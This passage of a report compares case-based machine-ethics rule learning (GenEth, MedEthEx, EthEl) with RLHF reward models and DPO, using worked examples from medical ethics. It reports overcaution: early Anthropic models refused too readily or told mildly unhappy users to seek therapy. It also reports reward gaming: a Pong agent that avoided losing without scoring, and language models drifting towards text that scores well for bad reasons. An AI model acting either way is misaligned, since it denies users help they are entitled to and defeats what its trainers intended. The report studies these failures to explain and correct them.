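Another worry is that when GenEth finds a contradiction, an ethicist who has made a mistake can always keep the verdict by naming a new feature, and the program cannot judge whether that feature matters. GenEth does, however, make the contradiction explicit. MedEthEx, with its three fixed duties, had no comparable way to add a distinction.

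### Choosing among six actions

A rule that compares two actions can also rank a longer list by comparing the actions in pairs. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, used this to go from a yes-or-no dilemma to all the decisions a robot makes in a working day. At each decision, the robot scores all its possible actions, sorts them by the principle and carries out the top one. If several tie for first, it may take any of them.

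The Andersons imagined a day in a care home for a fuller version of EthEl. The robot charges its battery until visiting residents becomes preferable. A resident deep in conversation puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay because little is at stake. Later he needs the same medicine to prevent serious pain. The robot reminds him again, he ignores it, and the robot tells a nurse. The Andersons thought it important that the principle selects the best action at every moment, because a robot that only checks whether an action is forbidden would have no reason to help anyone.

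The Andersons then built a working version with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), they gave a Nao robot six actions and seven duties. Ten perceptions, such as a low battery, a refused medicine or a patient who has not moved for a long time, determine how each action scores on each duty. In their worked example, every action scores 0 on the duties concerning harm to the patient, lack of interaction and prolonged immobility, so only the other four duties distinguish the actions.

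| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | -1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify the overseer | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Look for a task | -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

In this situation, the principle ranks reminding first. Charging would keep the robot ready and looking for a task would do some good, but the promise to remind the patient outweighs both. The robot could redo this ranking about ten times a second. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the system running both in simulation and on a real robot.

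### The Ethical Turing Test

To test the learned principles, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues had already suggested a moral version, in which a judge reads about a human's conduct and a machine's and picks the less moral. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the human. The Andersons thought this standard was too low, since people often behave badly, so they compared the machine with trained ethicists. They had also wanted to compare the principles each side gave to justify its answers, but their test compared only the choices.

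Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth's principles 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. (The paper says that each domain had 28 questions, but its totals fit only if there were 28 altogether. It also uses the label "Ethicist 3" for two different people and so never reaches an Ethicist 5.)

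One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The four outside ethicists also largely agreed with it, on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, or about 85% overall. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, however, on which the principle must return the verdict it learned from. An outside ethicist's agreement on one of these supports the original verdict but doesn't show how well the program generalises. Only the other 11 questions, which were new, test that.

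The Andersons also reported that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, and took this as evidence of consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so two ethicists must have disagreed on six questions and one on each of the other five. The project's ethicist, who had worked on the system, never disagreed. The four outside ethicists therefore split evenly on those six questions, and the project's ethicist made the majority.

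The most disputed domain was reconsidering a refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons had chosen medicine partly because its ethicists tend to agree. They now called this domain ethically sensitive and said that nobody was likely to leave such decisions to a machine, whereas agreement was clearer in the other three. The clearer agreement is reassuring for reminder robots, but the dispute over refused treatment weakens the earlier assumption that the right answers to those cases were settled.

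The Andersons expected better results if the questions were reworded to bring out the relevant ethical features. Some disagreement may have come from ethicists reading a short description differently, for example by taking a refusal to be more autonomous than the system's scores implied. But rewording would also steer the ethicists towards the features that GenEth uses, so higher agreement would be weaker evidence that those features are the right ones. GenEth also treats a unanimous verdict and a narrow majority alike. The Andersons suggested that a later version might attach a degree of certainty to each clause, depending on how many ethicists had agreed on the cases behind it.

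### Programs that retrieve cases and programs that judge them

Other researchers used expert cases without trying to extract a rule. Bruce McLaren drew on casuistry, which settles a new moral problem by comparing it with old ones whose answers people accept. His program Truth-Teller takes two cases about whether to tell someone the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, those that apply more strongly in one, and those that apply in only one. A person can then see why the two cases might deserve different answers.

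McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, works on the professional ethics of engineers. It stores past cases with the principles people used to resolve them, and predicts which cases and principles are relevant to a new one. It succeeded in finding relevant cases but performed less well than an ethics review board given the same task. Neither program issues a verdict, because McLaren thought ethical problems were too poorly defined for that. He intended the programs to help people build arguments. The Andersons replied that some narrow areas might be definable, and that an answer consistent with earlier decisions is useful to someone who needs advice.

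Marcello Guarini's neural network, which learned from cases of killing and letting die, classifies an action as acceptable or unacceptable from its motive and consequences, but gives no reasons. Guarini concluded that such a network could not be the whole of moral reasoning. A machine should be able to revise the cases it first learned from, since its designer may have got some of them wrong. Guarini argued that this kind of revision seems to need explicit principles, for example to work out which difference between two similar cases matters. GenEth applies this idea when it handles contradictions, although the ethicist, rather than the machine, reconsiders the cases.

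The Andersons also defended their choice of ILP over other learning methods. They reported that a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, covered fewer new cases when trained on the driving examples and produced a less clear rule. They also argued that methods which extract rules from a statistical model may need to set aside training cases, and that there are too few agreed cases in ethics to spare any.

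### Later rule learners

A group of Italian computer scientists began applying ILP to ethics in 2019. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) deals with customer service chatbots. Company codes of conduct require qualities such as honesty or empathy, but do not specify what a chatbot may say about a particular product. The program learns these detailed rules from sample exchanges that a trainer has labelled as unethical or not.

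In the first example, a chatbot describes a product as a healthy way to lose weight without any evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the program's first rule is that every answer is unethical. The second answer has supporting evidence and is acceptable, so the program narrows the rule to answers without such evidence. In the third example, the chatbot tells a customer that people who do not buy the product will get fat, which plays on emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth answer plays on emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program then adds a rule against spreading false beliefs. The search resembles the Andersons', but each verdict labels a single answer, whereas a GenEth verdict compares two actions. The learned rules do not weigh one duty against another, so they would not help with an honest answer that might distress the customer.

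Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, applied a similar method to an imaginary care robot, Hal, which consults a human teacher in each new kind of situation. In one example, a resident asks Hal to fetch another resident's insulin. From six labelled observations, the program learns that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless the robot has information that the person is not diabetic. In another example, set during the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns that taking a resident out of his room is unethical if he has tested positive. Hal later refuses to take a woman to the gym because she has tested positive, and can explain why.

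If Hal knows nothing about a resident's health, the insulin rule forbids the action while the infection rule allows it, because the designers recorded "not diabetic" in one example and "positive" in the other. Caution seems right for insulin, since a mistake could kill someone. But a resident with no test result might also be infectious, and neither the program nor the teacher accounted for that risk.

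Both papers demonstrate a method on a few invented examples, and neither compares the results with the judgement of independent ethicists. Dyoub and colleagues named the shortage of training examples as one of their main challenges and planned to collect many more scenarios. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) had presented the same shortage as a reason to prefer ILP, because it can generalise from a few cases while statistical methods need many.

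MedEthEx and EthEl both use the rule of lower bounds, which contains no weights. The 2020 survey also repeats the 2019 paper's mistaken claim that they give each duty a weight and choose the action with the highest weighted sum.

*XAI-LAW* (2026) applies the technique to law, presenting a logic-programming tool for modelling, explaining and learning legal decisions. Given the decisions and some background knowledge, the program looks for rules from which the decisions would follow. Law suits this approach because courts produce expert verdicts as part of their ordinary work, while a machine ethics project has to ask ethicists for each one.

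## How a reward is learned from people's comparisons

GenEth learned its driving principle from six cases, and an ethicist had to describe and judge each one. Judges have much less to do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They only choose between answers, so a company can collect tens of thousands of judgements.

### Requests, answers and choices

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the web, which is not the same as doing what someone asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

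The team first collected requests, or prompts. Most came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and hired labellers wrote others. Labellers also wrote example answers to some of the prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. This gave them a starting model whose answers were worth comparing.

For about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking produces comparisons quickly, since four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The full set therefore had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped. The labelling form also had boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

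Nearly half of these prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts, or a few hundred, asked for a moral judgement, and about 7% had sensitive content. InstructGPT therefore learned how to behave mostly from comparisons in which the better answer was clearer, more accurate or more polite.

### From choices to scores

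To build a reward model, the team takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which would pick the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r. This is the score of an answer to a particular request. Training has to find scores that fit the choices people made, which requires a formula linking scores to choices.

The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games, and the later work on language models kept it:

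P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The loss, which measures how badly the scores fit a choice, follows from the formula:

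loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking an antibiotic after feeling better. Answer A explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist, while answer B tells the person to stop. The reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts that 73.1% of people will prefer A. The table shows what happens after one person chooses.

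| | The person chooses A | The person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the reward model gave to that choice | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| Scores after one full-sized step | A 1.77, B 0.23 | A 0.77, B 1.23 |

After each comparison, the chosen answer's score rises and the other's falls, each by the probability the reward model had given to the opposite choice, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. In practice, training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's weights instead of the scores directly, so one comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers to other requests.

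The formula also handles disagreement. If three of four people choose A over B, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 75%, which needs a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10 points. GenEth, by contrast, treats a narrow majority like a unanimous verdict. This advantage is limited, though, because only one labeller judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons. The reward model can reflect disagreement on those only when different people choose differently on similar answers.

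If three people in four also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between A and C is 2.20 points. The reward model then predicts that nine people in ten will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. The prediction assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale, and they may not.

If everyone chooses A over B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, however large the gap gets. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The InstructGPT team trained its reward model on the comparisons only once, because repeated passes made the model fit its training data too closely.

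The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change it. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a MedEthEx score. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero.

The predicted probabilities can be fairly accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, compared them with people's actual choices. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness matched very well, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. InstructGPT's reward models predicted which answer labellers preferred with 72.4% accuracy for the labellers whose choices they were trained on, and 69.6% for other labellers. Guessing would give 50%, and a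 perfect score is unlikely because labellers often disagree with one another.

### Training against the reward

Once the reward model is ready, the language model can learn without further human judgements. In InstructGPT's last stage, the language model produced about 256,000 answers to some 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, in small steps to keep the training stable.

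The danger is that the reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer, so its scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable, and the language model may drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. InstructGPT's training used the same one:

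total reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

In this formula, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives that answer to the request, p_start is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 is 0.14 points, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.14 points means that only about 53% of people would prefer the answer to another, so even a slight preference can offset the penalty for a thousandfold change.

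Stiennon and colleagues used a stronger penalty, with a β of 0.05 for their final models. When they halved β from 0.10 to 0.05 in earlier runs, the average of the logarithm rose from 3.8 to 19. Bai and colleagues set β at only 0.001 and suspected that they did not need the penalty.

Collecting comparisons throughout training also helps keep the learned reward in line with what people want. Christiano and colleagues found that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Later comparisons let people mark such behaviour down.

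Bai and colleagues tested for this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained language models to score well on one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. To address this, they gave workers newly trained models to compare roughly every week for about five weeks and refit the reward model with the new choices.

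### Direct preference optimisation

It is also possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the total reward above. For any given reward, there is an exact formula for the language model that would maximise that total:

p_best(answer) = p_start(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

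Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the next step, which is to turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

r(answer) = β × ln(p_best(answer) / p_start(answer)) + β × ln Z

Z depends on the request but not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. Only the probabilities from the two language models remain. The language model being trained can therefore replace p_best, so that its own probabilities are used to compute the scores, and training can minimise the same loss directly.

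For example, suppose β is 1 and the model has become four times as likely as the starting model to give answer A, and half as likely to give answer B. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by ln 8, so the implied probability that a person prefers A is 8/9, or 89%. The loss is 0.12 if the labeller chose A, but 2.20 if the labeller chose B, in which case training will push the model strongly towards B.

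DPO thus needs neither PPO nor a separate reward model, although it still needs an unchanged copy of the starting model to supply p_start. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens DPO to ordinary supervised learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. The paper leaves open how well DPO works on requests unlike those in its training data, where a separate reward model might generalise differently.

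DPO can use the same people, choices and Bradley–Terry formula, but it trains the language model directly, without a separate network to score answers. Anyone with the language models from before and after training can still work out how much better one answer to a request scores than another.

### The people who did the comparing

Four projects between 2017 and 2022 took the method from simulated robots to chatbots.

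| Project | What people compared | Number of comparisons | Who compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games | 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game | Contractors new to the tasks, with a researcher standing in on two of the robot tasks |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries of the same Reddit post | 64,832 | Freelancers from Upwork and workers from two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge |
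| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Four to nine answers to a request | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Two replies at each turn of a conversation | About 162,000 | About 30 regular workers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a wider group from Mechanical Turk |

The contractors in 2017 received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds over each comparison. Their instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and then explained what counted as better. For a one-legged hopping robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height was only a tie-breaker. Contractors judging Atari games first had to play each game for five minutes.

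The instructions given to the people making comparisons strongly affect the reward. Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The robot learned better from their choices than from automatic comparisons based on the task's real score, apparently because standing upright was a useful first step.

By 2020, labellers were getting training as well as instructions. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore used their own judgement as the standard and hired people to match it. New labellers did paid practice, and sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest of them.

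The guidelines for summaries listed six qualities in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They had no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and labellers were to learn how through practice and feedback. Beauchamp and Childress similarly left open how to balance their four principles, but for the summaries, the researchers' feedback determined what counted as good balancing.

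For InstructGPT, OpenAI checked whether candidate labelers agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank answers. It also graded replies they wrote to sensitive requests and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and six out of seven for the written replies.

Nineteen of the labellers answered a survey about themselves. Three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In the corresponding survey for the summaries project, which had 21 replies, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

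The labellers followed OpenAI's guidelines on what to do when an answer could not be helpful, truthful and harmless at once. They put helpfulness to the user first while producing the training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. Even in the evaluation, they could prefer an answer that was much more helpful if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. These conditions resemble the minimum differentials in the Andersons' principles, except that the researchers wrote them in advance and each labeller judged whether they were met.

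Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. Bai and colleagues largely let them use their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that variety in the data would make up for the lack of close checking. The researchers invited experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and found that about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. From these 20, they chose those who had the most sophisticated and varied conversations, without checking which answers they preferred. The workers still had written instructions with worked examples, which warned them not to reward made-up facts, and a chat channel where the researchers discussed difficult cases.

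About 118,000 of Anthropic's comparisons were about helpfulness. In the other 44,000, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues later regretted asking for the more harmful reply, because it taught the reward model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early models refused too readily or advised anyone who expressed the slightest unhappiness to seek therapy. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger proportion of requests for help.

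That adjustment served the same purpose as the bounds on harm and benefit in MedEthEx. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the balance between helping and avoiding harm depended on the mixture of data. Nobody had to specify how much harm outweighs a given amount of help, so there was no written rule to check afterwards.

"Crowd" is therefore a loose word for these judges. In 2005, Rzepka and Araki hoped for machines that would imitate millions of people, but InstructGPT's labellers were only a few dozen people. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, and they worked from its guidelines. They were neither experts in ethics nor a sample of the public.

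### People and AI graders since 2025

Standard accounts of how to train a language model still include human comparisons. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant approach to aligning large models with human values and describes the same sequence of comparisons, reward model and fine-tuning. DPO also needs comparisons. Both people and AI models can now make these comparisons.

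Some of this was already happening in 2022, when Bai and colleagues trained their language models using 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written. For about a third of the comparisons, workers chose between replies that an earlier reward model had already picked, each as the best of several, usually 16.

Alongside human comparisons, developers now write down principles, often called a constitution, and have an AI model judge answers by them. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models to train three openly available models. Each model wrote candidate answers, scored them on written criteria drawn from the constitution and ranked them. The researchers fitted a reward to these rankings, so no person compared any answers at this stage.

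The researchers then compared this reward with three established reward models. On questions that set helpfulness against harm, it agreed with two of them about as often as the three agreed with one another, and with the third less often. Agreement was lower on the other tests, so AI rankings seem to be a fair substitute for some purposes and a poorer one for others.

Unlike DPO, which changes the form of what the machine learns, AI graders change who does the judging. A developer can use a grader's rankings in the Bradley–Terry loss just like a person's, and can mix the two. People still influence the result through the constitution, and perhaps through the grader if its training included human comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say what share of today's training data comes directly from people, and it probably varies between developers.

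Human choices seem most useful when one answer is clearly better than another, because people then probably have a stable preference that a comparison can record. But a comparison records a choice even when people have no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, people may make up a preference on the spot or have none at all.

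## The same four cases fitted by a rule and by a reward

With only four MedEthEx patients, it is possible to fit a reward by hand and compare it with the written rule. Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are original to this report. The reward here starts from the duty scores that the team assigned, which gives it an advantage over a chatbot's reward model, which has only the words of an answer. Both methods use the same judges and scores, so any difference between them comes from the form of what they learn.

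### Why fixed weights fail

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of the duty scores, with fixed weights a for nonmaleficence, b for beneficence and c for autonomy. The better action must get the higher reward, so the weighted sum of the differentials must be positive for every patient.

| Patient | Differentials | Sum that must be positive |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | -4, -4, +3 | -4a - 4b + 3c |
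| Rumour | 0, -2, +2 | -2b + 2c |
| Cancer | +2, +2, -2 | 2a + 2b - 2c |
| Facial growth | 0, +4, -2 | 4b - 2c |

Adding the antibiotic sum to twice the cancer sum cancels the terms in a and b and leaves -c, which must be positive, so c is negative. Adding twice the rumour sum to the facial-growth sum cancels the terms in b and leaves 2c, which must also be positive, so c is positive. No weights can therefore satisfy all four patients.

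The conflict comes mainly from the antibiotic and cancer patients. For the cancer patient, harm and benefit together must outweigh autonomy. The antibiotic patient has twice as much at stake on both duties, but his autonomy differential is only 3 instead of 2. Any sensible weights that favour treating the cancer patient will therefore favour treating the antibiotic patient even more strongly, although the doctor should accept his refusal. Only a negative weight on autonomy avoids this, and it would count respect for a patient's wishes as a fault.

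Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that linear weights are not "sufficiently expressive", citing their 2005 symposium paper, and Anderson and Anderson later said they had proved this formally. That rules out a weighted sum, but a reward can take other forms.

Pontier and Hoorn (2012) met the same obstacle with the program they describe in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. They gave autonomy a weight of 1, nonmaleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52, on scores half the size of MedEthEx's. They tried the program on six cases from Buchanan and Brock, including the four MedEthEx patients, and the weighted sum gave the right answer in five. For the antibiotic patient, it scored accepting the refusal at about -0.3 and trying again at 0.76, so the program would have challenged a fully autonomous refusal. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added 2 points to any action with the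 highest autonomy score, which raised accepting to about 1.7.

### Two rewards that fit all 18 cases

Their bonus suggests a general repair. A weighted sum assumes that moving from +1 to +2 on autonomy is worth exactly half as much as moving from -1 to +1, and the verdicts give no reason to believe this. So let each autonomy score have its own number of points:

reward = 2 × nonmaleficence score + beneficence score + autonomy points

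Trying again gets 0 autonomy points, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous gets 3, and accepting a fully autonomous one gets 13.

This can be checked against the 18 cases by grading the harm and the lost benefit at stake from 0 (none) to 2 (severe or major). Because the two actions have opposite scores on these duties, accepting the refusal scores higher than trying again whenever its autonomy points exceed 4 times the harm plus 2 times the lost benefit. That total is at most 12, so accepting a fully autonomous refusal, which has 13 points, scores higher in all nine such cases. Accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous has only 3 points, so it scores higher only when there is no harm and at most some lost benefit (a total of 0 or 2). In the other seven cases the total is at least 4, and trying again scores higher. These answers match the learned rule's in all 18 cases.

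Another reward fits the four cases equally well. It multiplies the nonmaleficence score by 5 and gives 0, 3 or 25 autonomy points. The table shows what each reward gives the two actions for the four training patients.

| Patient | Better action | Harm weight 2: accept / try again | Harm weight 5: accept / try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | 7 / 6 | 13 / 12 |
| Rumour | Accept | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
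| Cancer | Try again | 0 / 3 | -3 / 6 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

For this dilemma, a reward can represent everything the rule represents. Both rewards add up a separate contribution from each duty, and they differ from a weighted sum only in the uneven spacing of the autonomy points. What the Andersons called "non-linear relationships between duties" can therefore be explained here by the scale for a single duty. Fixed weights would have worked if the team had scored autonomy as 0, 3 and 13.

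Philosophers have terms for that jump from 3 to 13. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) start from the view that reasons for and against an action have weights, and that the heavier side settles what to do. Other facts can change those weights without being reasons themselves. An amplifier makes a reason heavier, an attenuator makes it lighter and an undercutter cancels it. Here, the patient's wishes are a reason for accepting his refusal, and full autonomy amplifies it. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate weights from judged cases with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the candidate weights that fit best. They describe the Andersons' approach as perhaps the closest to their own, although their method produces a set of numbers.

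### What the four verdicts leave open

Both of these rewards were chosen with all 18 answers known, whereas MedEthEx had only four. A reward can be fitted to those four verdicts by requiring the better action to win by at least one point for each patient and keeping the numbers as small as possible. The rumour and facial-growth cases together then require a beneficence weight of at least 1, and the rumour and cancer cases require a nonmaleficence weight of at least 1. The resulting autonomy points are 0, 3 and 9.

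This is the points rule that fitted the four verdicts earlier, and it gets the same one of the 18 cases wrong. In that case, a refusal that is not fully autonomous leads to some harm but no lost benefit, and the rule gives 2 points to accepting the refusal and 1 to trying again. Pontier and Hoorn's weights, with the bonus included, also get only this case wrong. To correct it, Pontier and Hoorn would have to raise the weight on nonmaleficence above 1, and so above the weight on autonomy, which they set highest because they considered it the most important duty.

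MedEthEx gave the ethicists' answer in this case because its search favors rules with few bounds. A reward fitted with a preference for small numbers gives a different answer. Neither preference has a medical basis, but with only four verdicts to learn from, the choice between them determines the answer.

To fit all 18 verdicts, the nonmaleficence weight has to be larger than the beneficence weight, but it has no upper limit. A weight twice as large works, and so does one 500 times as large, provided that the points for full autonomy rise to match. The verdicts are consistent with Ross's view that avoiding harm is the stricter duty, but they don't determine how much stricter it is.

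### Two actions outside the 18 cases

That freedom matters when the choice changes. Suppose a doctor can offer two treatments and the patient will accept either, though his decision is not fully autonomous. Action X would prevent some harm but deprive him of a major improvement in his quality of life, so it scores 1, -2 and 1. Action Y would bring the improvement but not prevent the harm, so it scores 0, 2 and 1. This pair lies outside the 18 cases because the actions don't have opposite scores or differ on autonomy.

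The reward with a harm weight of 2 gives X 3 points and Y 5, so it favours Y. The reward with a harm weight of 5 gives X 6 points and Y 5, so it favours X. The choice switches from Y to X when the harm weight passes 4, and none of the 18 verdicts helps determine whether the weight should be above or below 4.

The learned rule does not settle the choice between X and Y. The differentials for X over Y are +1, -4 and 0, which satisfy the clause learned from the cancer patient. Those for Y over X are -1, +4 and 0, which satisfy the clauses learned from the rumour and facial-growth patients, so under the rule each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson count such a pair as equally preferable, but this tie comes from a gap in the training cases, and no ethicist has judged the two actions equal. A doctor who tests both directions can see that the rule fails to decide, whereas a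 doctor using either reward would see only a score for each action and a clear winner.

Real reward models also differ in this way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons. When all ten scored the same answers, the variance of their scores averaged more than 4 in each of four groups of test questions, or a spread of around two points. The models differed by more than a constant, which alone would not have changed their choices. Some of the spread may still be harmless, since two rewards can give very different scores but rank every pair the same way, as the two rewards above do on all 18 cases.

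Developers can use such disagreement as a warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures how much the scores of several reward models differ, and treats a wide spread as a sign that an answer is unlike the training data. The medical example suggests using this measure with care. The two rewards agree on the antibiotic patient and disagree about X and Y, yet their scores for accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal (7 and 13) are further apart than their scores for X (3 and 6). In this example, developers would need to compare the rewards' choices rather than their raw scores to get the right warning.

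With three actions, the rule can rank them in a circle. Accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal scores -2, -2 and +2, and trying again scores +2, +2 and -1. A third option that neither causes nor prevents harm, brings no benefit and respects his wishes to some degree scores 0, 0 and +1. Under the rule, accepting beats trying again, trying again beats the third option, and the third option beats accepting. None of these results holds in reverse. In 2006 the team had left open whether relationships between duties are transitive (so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and Anderson and Anderson later wrote that a principle can define a transitive relation by which a machine sorts its actions. The MedEthEx rule does not define one when there are three actions to sort. The problem does not arise in MedEthEx because its doctor has only two options. A reward cannot produce such a circle,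 since it gives each action one number. Both rewards rank accepting first, trying again second and the third option last.

### Judges who disagree

So far every verdict has been unanimous. Now suppose that 30% of judges think the doctor should try again with the antibiotic patient. That share may be low if the judges are members of the public, since Pontier and Hoorn thought that perhaps most laypeople would question a refusal of life-saving medicine, and that doing so need not be seen as inhuman.

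Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference for "accept" corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The reward with a harm weight of 2 has a gap of 1 point. Lowering its points for full autonomy from 13 to 12.85 makes it fit the 70% preference, and all 18 verdicts stay the same because 12.85 is still more than 12.

ILP cannot do this if the judges' verdicts go in as they are. The majority's verdict makes the differentials -4, -4 and +3 a true example, while the minority's makes them a false one, and no rule can both include and exclude the same point. A single dissenter among a hundred judges would make the task impossible.

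One way to avoid this is to take a majority vote first and give the program only the winning verdict. The program then learns the same rule as before, which does not reflect the 30%.

GenEth handles contradictions by checking what the description has missed. Pontier and Hoorn wondered whether pressure from a religious leader might mean that this patient's decision is not free of outside constraints. If the dissenting judges think so, they would score his autonomy at +1, and under the rule the doctor should then try again, which is also Buchanan and Brock's answer for a patient who refuses the same antibiotic out of an irrational fear. The two groups of judges would then agree on the rule and disagree only about the patient. An ethicist could discover this by asking the judges for their reasons. Someone who had only the gap of 0.85 could not distinguish this disagreement from a real difference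 over values, or from careless answers by some of the judges.

A real reward model adds another difficulty because it has to turn words into a score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines an instability in which rewording two answers reverses the model's preference, even though their substance and people's preference stay the same. MedEthEx also depends on wording when a doctor answers its questions about a patient, but its rule always gives the same answer for the same scores.

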